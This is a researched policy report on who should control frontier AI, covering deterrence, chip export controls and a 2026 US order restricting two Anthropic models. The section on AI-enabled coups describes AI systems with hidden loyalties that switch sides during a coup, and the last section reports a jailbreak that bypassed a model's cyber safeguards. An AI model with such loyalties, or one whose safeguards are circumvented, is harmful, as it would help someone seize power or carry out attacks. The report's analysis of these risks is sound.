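Critics doubt that deterrence would be stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it could slow AI progress for a while but is unlikely to stop it permanently, and that it risks military escalation. If developers became very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat would be missiles, a situation the paper describes as dangerously unstable. Better security for model weights, which the nonproliferation part of the strategy requires, could therefore make deterrence more dangerous.

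Although Thompson wants companies to defer to the state, he worries about the effect of denying chips to China. As long as China needs chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced ones, it has a reason to leave Taiwan alone. Once China is cut off, it loses less by destroying TSMC's factories, and if AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons, it might prefer that nobody has the chips.

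*What's wrong with calling it an 'AI race'?*, an opinion piece in India's Mint, argues that AI development is not a race. It says a race needs a finish line, a large prize for crossing it first, and no prize for those who come later, and that AI meets none of these conditions. It treats self-improving AI as the best counterargument, but says the gains would have to compound faster than they spread to others, without diminishing returns. It also warns that the race metaphor gives generals and spies undue influence and sidelines competition and safety regulators.

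Evidence can partly settle whether leads last. OpenAI caught up quickly with Anthropic in the British cyber tests, which gives some support to the critics' view that they don't. But neither company had a model that could do AI research without people, so the tests provide little evidence about the case that worries Hendrycks and colleagues most.

### Whether AI will be decisive force

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known critics of the premise that AI is a new kind of force. In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, they use "normal" to describe today's AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. Narayanan means that companies and institutions need decades to reorganise around a normal technology, however quickly its test scores rise, and that people can stay in control of it in the meantime. Electricity and the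 internet were also normal in this sense, and he stresses in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that the word does not mean AI is unimportant.

Slow adoption does not protect against attackers, who can do harm without first reorganising a company. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). For misuse, they rely instead on the balance between attack and defence. Their example is automated tools for finding software flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program many unusual inputs until it breaks. These tools have been better than any human at this for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers could use them, but so could defenders, who know their own systems better, and software became safer.

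The essay also disputes the nuclear analogy, because the methods for building AI are well known and rival states can match the best models within months. Hendrycks and colleagues defend comparing chips to uranium by citing a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard tests. That correlation is a reason to control chips before a model is trained, but controlling them does not help much once someone has published the model's weights.

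Narayanan and Kapoor expect nonproliferation to become more and more intrusive. A government that wants to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then hosted access, then perhaps research and the movement of researchers. They cite the US government's attempts to control encryption software, which included export restrictions and a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually ended those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

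Narayanan and Kapoor call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts something before harm has occurred, burdens people who would not themselves cause the harm, and bypasses the ordinary process of lawmaking. The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models does all three, while a testing law passed by Congress would do only the first two. They do not oppose every restriction. They regard testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare, and chip export controls as modest. Their preferred policy is resilience, which includes paying experts to report software flaws, helping hospitals and power grids test their defences, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

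Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about cyberattacks less than they seem to. Both groups think that well-maintained software can withstand better attack tools, but that old infrastructure is exposed because operators often cannot update it in time. Narayanan and Kapoor would repair the infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues would also keep the tools from attackers, because repairs take years. Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic about biology, because a virus multiplies by itself and a cure may come too late.

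The teenager in Smith's story needs a laboratory to make the virus and post it to him. Screening orders, a form of resilience, could catch his without any restriction on AI, but it would need to work at every supplier, and a single failure could be catastrophic.

Evidence published since that essay strengthens the case that AI can be a weapon, at least in cyber operations. It does not show that AI amounts to decisive force in the sense of the first premise. A model that can take over a weakly defended company network is a serious weapon, but it cannot defeat a state. Smith and Thompson both rely on forecasts on this point, and most of their evidence is that the people who build the systems believe the forecasts. Those people know the technology well but have an interest in making it sound powerful.

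### Whether a refusal is a veto

The argument also depends on treating a company's refusal as a veto over the state. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted by Noahpinion, accepts that private firms probably should not set policy for the military. He thinks the rational response would have been for the government to cancel Anthropic's contract and say publicly that it would not accept such terms. By threatening to ruin the company instead, the government told every investor in the country to do business on its terms or not at all. Ball considers this an attack on private property.

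His objection holds as long as the government can buy elsewhere. OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified use on the same day that the government broke with Anthropic, so the military kept the capability despite losing a supplier. A refusal becomes a veto when only one company has the capability, or when a company can switch off a system in the middle of an operation. Neither was clearly true in March 2026, though either could become true if one developer pulled far ahead.

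Other critics asked why the government treated only Anthropic as the holder of a weapon. If frontier AI is too dangerous for private control, so are OpenAI's and Google's models. If the government had been acting on the monopoly argument, it would have imposed the same rule on every company with such models, including those that sell nothing to the military. Instead it singled out one company after a contract dispute, which suggests that it wanted to discipline a supplier. Smith and Thompson were arguing about where AI is heading, so this does not refute them, but it makes the episode a poor example of their principle.

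### The danger of control by the state

The remaining premise, that the state must have the final say, seems the safest, but it assumes that the state is not itself the main danger. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, explain why AI could undermine this assumption. They are concerned with systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. The mechanism, with some of the steps spelled out, works as follows:

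1. Today, even a dictator depends on other people. Soldiers have to use force for him, and civil servants have to carry out his decisions (*AI-enabled coups*, in its summary, starts from this point).
2. These people can refuse. A ruler who gives a flagrantly illegal order risks a mutiny, a leak or a strike.
3. Advanced AI could do their jobs, including much of the work of fighting and administration.
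4. Whoever controls the AI could make it loyal to a single leader instead of to the law.
5. That leader would no longer need the people who might refuse, and could seize or keep power without them.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists two dangers besides this open loyalty. An AI system could have a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, serving the army in daily use but someone else during a coup. A few people could also get exclusive access to the strongest capabilities and use them to outplan and outmanoeuvre everyone else. According to the report, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

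Until now, states have exercised their monopoly on force through millions of people, whose consent has been one of its limits. An automated army would give a president a more complete monopoly than Weber's theory described. It would also make an AI company's refusal to cooperate more valuable, since the company might be one of the few parties whose cooperation a ruler still needs.

Davidson and colleagues still see a role for governments. They want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the strongest systems with several parties. They want governments to supervise frontier developers more closely, adopt principles for their own use of AI and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures are meant to prevent anyone from having exclusive control, and would hinder Smith's warlords as much as an ambitious president.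 The evidence for the mechanism is still theoretical, because no existing system can replace an army or a civil service.

Libertarian critics have a similar distrust of government, but theirs does not depend on a forecast of superhuman AI. The Cato Institute cites Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, who said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Cato fears that a president could call a model dangerous because he dislikes its politics, or use the threat to force companies into agreements that are voluntary only in name. It also argues that developing and using AI involves expression protected by the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech.

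Legal scholars disagree on how far that protection goes. Salib, in the *Washington University Law Review*, argues that AI outputs are not protected speech because nobody communicates through them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, think the First Amendment may give algorithms or outputs some protection. They think administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment also make model licensing and secrecy rules for research vulnerable in court. But even if Salib is right, Cato's complaint about political punishment remains, because a company's own statements about surveillance or the president are speech even if its chatbot's answers are not.

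Adam Thierer objects to government control on economic grounds. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he describes markets as a process of discovery, in which many companies try different ideas and customers find out which ones work. If the government owned AI companies, or held shares in them, officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches to support. The losses would be hard to measure because they would include ideas that nobody tried. This is a strong argument against public ownership, Thierer's main target, but a weaker one against narrow security rules. A ban on selling attack tools to a hostile intelligence service would not affect most experiments, and Thierer accepts generally applicable regulation as an alternative to ownership.

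### Amodei's case for a power to block

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei agrees with Thompson and Smith that AI is becoming a dominant source of military power. He compares a country without powerful AI, or one only three years behind, to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But he worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of it. Like Davidson and colleagues, he fears that an automated drone army would obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers might object to.

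Amodei proposes that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model, much as the US aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft. Outside experts would first test the model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could act only on these grounds, and the law would have to protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He would also limit the state itself by banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and giving courts and legislators oversight of them, possibly through an off switch held by judges or a legal panel. He thinks stricter measures may be necessary if AI later comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

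Amodei would give the government a veto over his models but not the right to use them as it likes. These positions are consistent because the power to stop a model is different from the power to command it. Under his proposal, the government could keep a dangerous model off the market and the company could still decline to supply a particular use, so a release or a new military use would need the agreement of both. Thompson wants only one party to decide. Two vetoes make abuse harder, but they also make it harder to act in an emergency, and Luckey's complaint that nobody elected the company's executives still applies to the company's veto.

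Other critics suspect a commercial motive. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that opponents would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* made that accusation, arguing that only rich companies could afford the tests and that the rules would suppress open-source competitors. The concern is reasonable, because rules that a large company writes tend to suit large companies. It would be weaker if public funds paid for the tests, or if the threshold exempted small developers. Amodei does propose a computing-power threshold, but a well-funded open-weight developer could still exceed it.

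### Forecasts of capability and trust in governments

Much of Smith's disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor comes from their different forecasts. Most of Smith's argument would fail if AI spread as slowly as electricity did and helped defenders as much as attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor favor measures such as better patching of hospital computers, which would hardly be enough if one company had superintelligence in three years.

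Smith and Davidson and colleagues both expect AI that could overpower existing institutions, so their forecasts do not explain why they reach such different conclusions. Smith is more afraid of an unaccountable company executive, while Davidson and colleagues are equally afraid of a president who no longer needs other people's cooperation. Cato's position also depends mostly on distrust. Cato accepts that the most dangerous uses of AI call for guardrails, but considers it just as urgent to define the government's own powers.

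Some authors treat uncertainty about AI as a reason to act. *Radical Optionality* assumes a real possibility that AI will be as consequential as the industrial revolution within ten years. It proposes that governments start building competent institutions before the dangers are proven, because this takes years and nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. Expert staff and better tests would be useful under almost any forecast. Applying the same reasoning to coercive powers is riskier, because a future government will inherit them even if the forecast was wrong.

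By the end of 2026, political leaders were talking more like Smith than like Narayanan and Kapoor. Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* reports that after a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, apparently carried out with the help of AI, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Almost everyone in this debate would agree, but they disagree about which humans should have that control. Better measurements of AI cannot settle this disagreement, because a model powerful enough to justify state control would also be more dangerous in the hands of a bad government.

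## Export controls on chips and computing power

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since October 2022, more than three years before it used the same body of law against a model. Chips are the easiest input for export law to control because they are physical goods from a handful of suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for frontier models, TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

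The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The bureau's original rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), restricted both advanced chips and items meant for supercomputers in China. It cited China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology also serves the armed forces.

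### How a control works

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 5,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips for a data centre. Under the rules in force in December 2026, the seller has to take four steps:

1. It classifies the product. Advanced AI chips have the control number 3A090, and computers that contain them have 4A090. The classification depends mainly on the chip's performance.
2. It looks up the destination. China belongs to "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, and needs a licence. Since November 2026 Malaysia has needed one too, unless the buyer is an American company or belongs to one.
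3. It checks the buyer and the intended use. A company with its headquarters in China needs a licence wherever it takes delivery. So does any buyer on the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign organisations that it considers a security concern.
4. It applies for the licence. The regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, require a purchase order and the total computing power of the shipment, and BIS generally licenses no more chips than the order specifies.

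BIS then decides under a published policy, which may be a presumption of denial or a case-by-case review. To restrict something immediately, it can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement without public rulemaking. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had used such letters to block chip sales to China before the order against Anthropic.

US law covers the H200s in this example even though they would fly from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over certain foreign-made goods if their design or production relies on specified American technology or software, or on factory equipment derived from it. Nearly every advanced chip meets that condition. BIS extended this approach in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024),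 and the version for advanced chips still applies worldwide, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The performance formula

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, which make up most of a neural network's work, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Manufacturers' datasheets already count them this way, so the datasheet figure can be used for "2 × MacTOPS". Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts, excluding any speed gained by skipping zeros.

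The regulations also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a seller could replace one large chip with several small ones, each below the limit. Nvidia's published figures for 8-bit operations give these results:

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | About 19 |
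| H20 | 296 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | About 2.9 |

Under the thresholds that BIS set in 2023, the strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800, and the H100 and H200 have more than three times that. A second category starts at 2,400 for all but the least dense chips, and the H20 is 32 points below that. This category also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their density is 3.2 or more, and the H20 is just under that density. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay below both limits.

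TPP measures a chip's arithmetic performance but does not account for its memory. The H20 can read about 4 terabytes per second from its memory, compared with 3.35 for a standard H100. This matters little for training, which needs a lot of arithmetic, but generating an answer requires reading the model's weights from memory again for each new piece of text. The H20 is therefore poor for training a frontier model but quite good for running one.

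### From the 2022 rule to the Diffusion Rule

Nvidia had designed around the first rule too. Under that rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it had both a processing performance of at least 4,800 and a data link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the link to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data link test and rewrote the chip's control entry in its present form. A companion rule, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the restrictions on chipmaking machines.

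In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing requirements to the whole world and to some model weights. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, and countries under an arms embargo could expect refusal. For most of the rest, the Bureau of Industry and Security set a cap of 790 million TPP per country through 2027, equal to about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. Some approved data-centre companies had separate, larger allowances, and small orders did not count toward the cap.

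The caps were meant to stop China from obtaining through third countries what it could not buy directly, and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and allied states. But they also applied to friendly countries such as Poland and Israel. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It had no replacement ready, and for the next 18 months companies were unsure which parts of earlier guidance still applied.

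### H20 and H200 sales to China

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. By August the administration was willing to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the quarter to October 2025.

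Trump went further in December 2025 and agreed to the sale of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. The formal policy followed in January 2026 and replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). To qualify, a seller could ship to China no more than half of what it shipped to American customers, and the sales could not reduce the production capacity available to those customers. The chips also had to go through the United States for independent testing and incurred a 25% tariff there. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

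Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but few chips arrived. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described July deliveries as negligible. In August the Chinese government let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Several large internet companies later received about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission (Reuters, cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and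 gave no reason (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

For most of 2026, then, China's own government was the main obstacle to H200 imports. It wanted its companies to buy Chinese processors.

### Renting chips abroad

A developer in Shanghai can use a chip in a Malaysian data centre without the chip entering China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. In October 2023 BIS restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not say whether renting out computing power counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links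 their rise to Chinese demand for rented computing power.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of controlled equipment if that use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. The bill had not become law by November, when BIS restricted remote access anyway. BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the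 government.

The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another D:5 country. That is about 758 H100s or H200s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a figure of about 750. Under this threshold alone, the Malaysian company with 5,000 chips could rent 750 to a Chinese developer but not 800.

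The limit is low compared with the thousands of chips in a large training run, and operators can't avoid it by splitting one cluster among several buildings, because linked data centres count together. The limit also applies if an operator starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive. If an operator does not disclose enough about its customers to show that it complies, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. Systems that only rank or recommend products and content are exempt. A Chinese developer could still rent a smaller number of chips from each of several unconnected operators, but training a single large model that way would be harder.

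The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

Its legal basis is uncertain. BIS says that its older rules already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's capacity, and that companies in breach should report themselves. Many of these companies had relied on BIS's earlier advice that no licence was needed. WilmerHale doubts that existing law lets BIS regulate the service of providing computing power, as opposed to the export of chips. Limits on court review of export controls may make it difficult for an operator to test this in court.

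The investment bank Jefferies thought the rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, but Nvidia expected no effect because other customers were waiting for its chips (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)).

### Smuggling

Smugglers have moved some chips into China. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath in a closed session that some had ended up there, according to a congressman quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Huang maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. The inquiries centre on one customer, Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that is alleged to have helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau, Frame and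 colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Huang briefly lost his post in November after acknowledging an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials considered a Chinese asset. Huang says he never believed she was a spy, and Beijing denies trying to spy on him.

The scale of the smuggling is much less certain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because nobody could observe the trade directly. Import statistics for Southeast Asia do not narrow it much, because lawful rental would produce the same surge in deliveries as smuggling.

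Nvidia announced larger export-control programmes on 30 November (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). A seller can prevent careless sales by checking its customers, but chips already in a foreign warehouse have to be counted in person.

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

China has far less computing power than the United States. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, a podcast recorded in October 2026, Aqib Zakaria put the median estimates at about one million H100 equivalents for Chinese-designed chips in China and more than 30 million for the United States. He and a colleague calculated that Chinese companies could use almost another million remotely, mainly in Southeast Asia. He calls all these numbers hazy, and the first million excludes Nvidia chips in China. Even so, the podcast's worst case was an American lead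 of ten to one. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, each roughly one H100 equivalent, would have added more than half as much computing power as the Chinese-designed chips provide.

The gap alone does not prove that the controls caused it, because American companies also spend enormous sums on data centres. Chipmaking offers more direct evidence. Since 2019 the Netherlands has barred ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, which use extreme-ultraviolet light, so SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has to make AI processors on older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Industry insiders quoted in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) think that only about 40% of the chips on each SMIC wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. An analyst at the broker Bernstein adds that Chinese chipmakers cannot make their circuits any smaller with the tools they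 have.

The controls seem less effective when judged by the quality of Chinese models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the gap narrowed during three years of escalating restrictions, and that several Chinese model families are now at or near the frontier at a fraction of the cost. They cite traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of the traffic among its top models in 2026.

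Those figures show that Chinese models are popular, but a cheap model can be popular without being the most capable. They also can't show how good Chinese models would have been without the controls, which remains unknown. Chinese developers were never fully cut off, because they could lawfully buy the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, and rent better chips abroad after that. The controls probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive for them, but did not stop them from building models nearly as capable as American ones.

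### Whether they speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Critics argue that any delay export controls cause will be followed by a stronger rival. If Nvidia cannot sell in China, Huawei has a protected home market in which to earn money and improve its chips. Chinese toolmakers have benefited in the same way, and Bernstein estimates that their share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Foreign toolmakers would also lose revenue that funds the research that keeps them ahead. ASML, for example, earned 19% of its revenue in China in the first nine months of 2026.

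Beijing's treatment of the H200 counts against this argument. China could have bought a better chip than its own industry offered, but mostly refused it to steer demand to domestic suppliers. If China pursues self-sufficiency even when Nvidia is allowed to sell, more sales would not have prevented that pursuit. Graylin and Rosenwasser interpret the refusal differently, as evidence that China is not sacrificing every other goal to race towards human-level AI. Critics could also reply that Beijing learned not to depend on American supplies because of years of controls. Both are plausible, but neither implies that lifting the controls now would make China dependent again.

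Nick Brown, a co-founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, accepts that China will keep trying to catch up in chipmaking and wants to slow it down. He regards lithography as the hardest part of chipmaking for China to replace. China imported roughly 90 immersion lithography machines, the more advanced type of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine, in each of 2024 and 2025. This was nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of these machines. Brown argues that at this rate China could approach or even reach parity with the United States in making AI chips within a decade, whereas cutting off these imports could preserve the American advantage into the 2030s. But a ban would also restrict the supply of ordinary chips made with DUV machines, including the 28-nanometre chips used in cars and consumer electronics, about two-thirds of which China produces.

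The disagreement is largely about timing. A five-year delay would be very valuable if AI became militarily decisive in that time, even if Chinese industry ended up stronger. If AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the United States would bear most of the drawbacks for a lead that mattered little.

### Bills in Congress and OpenAI's position

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to attach three bills to the annual defence act, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The bills gained support after the Nvidia scandal. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include them, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defence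 act every year for half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress at least 30 days' notice before the Commerce Department approved certain chip exports to China. A House committee supported the bill by 42 votes to 2, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). But Congress could block a licence only by enacting a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so in practice the bill would mostly make unpopular sales public before they happened.

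The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to support location checks and licence holders to report credible signs of diversion. These measures would make smuggling harder to hide but would not reveal who was renting a chip that had stayed in place. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of most remaining DUV machines to China and the servicing of machines already there. If allies did not adopt similar rules within eight months, the United States could extend its controls to foreign equipment.

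OpenAI's position changed during the autumn. Congressional aides and lobbyists told Politico in October that it had stopped pushing for chip controls (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*). On 12 November, Bloomberg reported that the company had privately told lawmakers it supported tighter limits. According to Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*, OpenAI argues publicly that a lead in chips lets American developers pace their work responsibly and gives governments time to improve oversight. Anthropic had already publicly endorsed all three bills.

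Both companies would also gain commercially if their Chinese competitors had fewer chips. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute thinks many of the industry's safety concerns are genuine but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Nvidia's opposition was also commercially motivated. A year earlier, it had led the lobbying that got the GAIN AI Act removed from the previous defence act. The measure would have given American customers priority for advanced chips.

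## Export controls on AI models

Chip controls affect AI models only indirectly, by making them harder to train. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied the same export laws to two finished models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look harmful. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

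Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, warned the White House that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards with a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report, cites a person familiar with the discussions who said that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were among those who had tense calls with Dario Amodei.

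On Friday, 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to have a licence to export or transfer two of its models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer, but its other models stayed available.

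After daily talks, Lutnick wrote again on 26 June. Under the new terms, first reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign staff. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he also noted Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that he reserved the right to change the scope of the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

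Fable 5 remained unavailable after the letter of 26 June. The department lifted the remaining controls on the evening of 30 June, and users got the model back the next day.

### Two accounts of the weakness

The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks. As Rozenshtein relays it, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government showed that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. By this account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and it refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who also blamed the company's reaction. According to public reports cited by the law firm Mayer Brown, the method gave access to the model's unrestricted cyber skills, such as finding zero-days and writing working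 attack code.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), which said that the demonstration the company had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and that the government had presented its evidence only orally. Anthropic later ran its own comparison and reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested could do this too, including Haiku 4.5, one of its own older models.

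These are a company's tests of its own product, but the government has published no evidence for its more alarming account. In late July, Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the technical details were still unclear and that it was not known whether any third party had confirmed them. A security researcher quoted by the R Street Institute had read the findings and considered them ordinary defensive work. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

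The published evidence therefore favours Anthropic's account of what this jailbreak could do, but it is less reassuring about future ones. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards, so a complete failure of those safeguards would have given the public the restricted version. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range. It said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 but that someone probably would eventually. An official who heard both statements three days after the release could reasonably have been worried even if Amazon's finding was minor.

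Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

### Why the order shut out Americans too

The export regulations define a "foreign person" as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. Anthropic did not know which of its users were foreign persons. As R Street points out, customers register with an email address and a form with no question about nationality, and they can disguise their location with a virtual private network.

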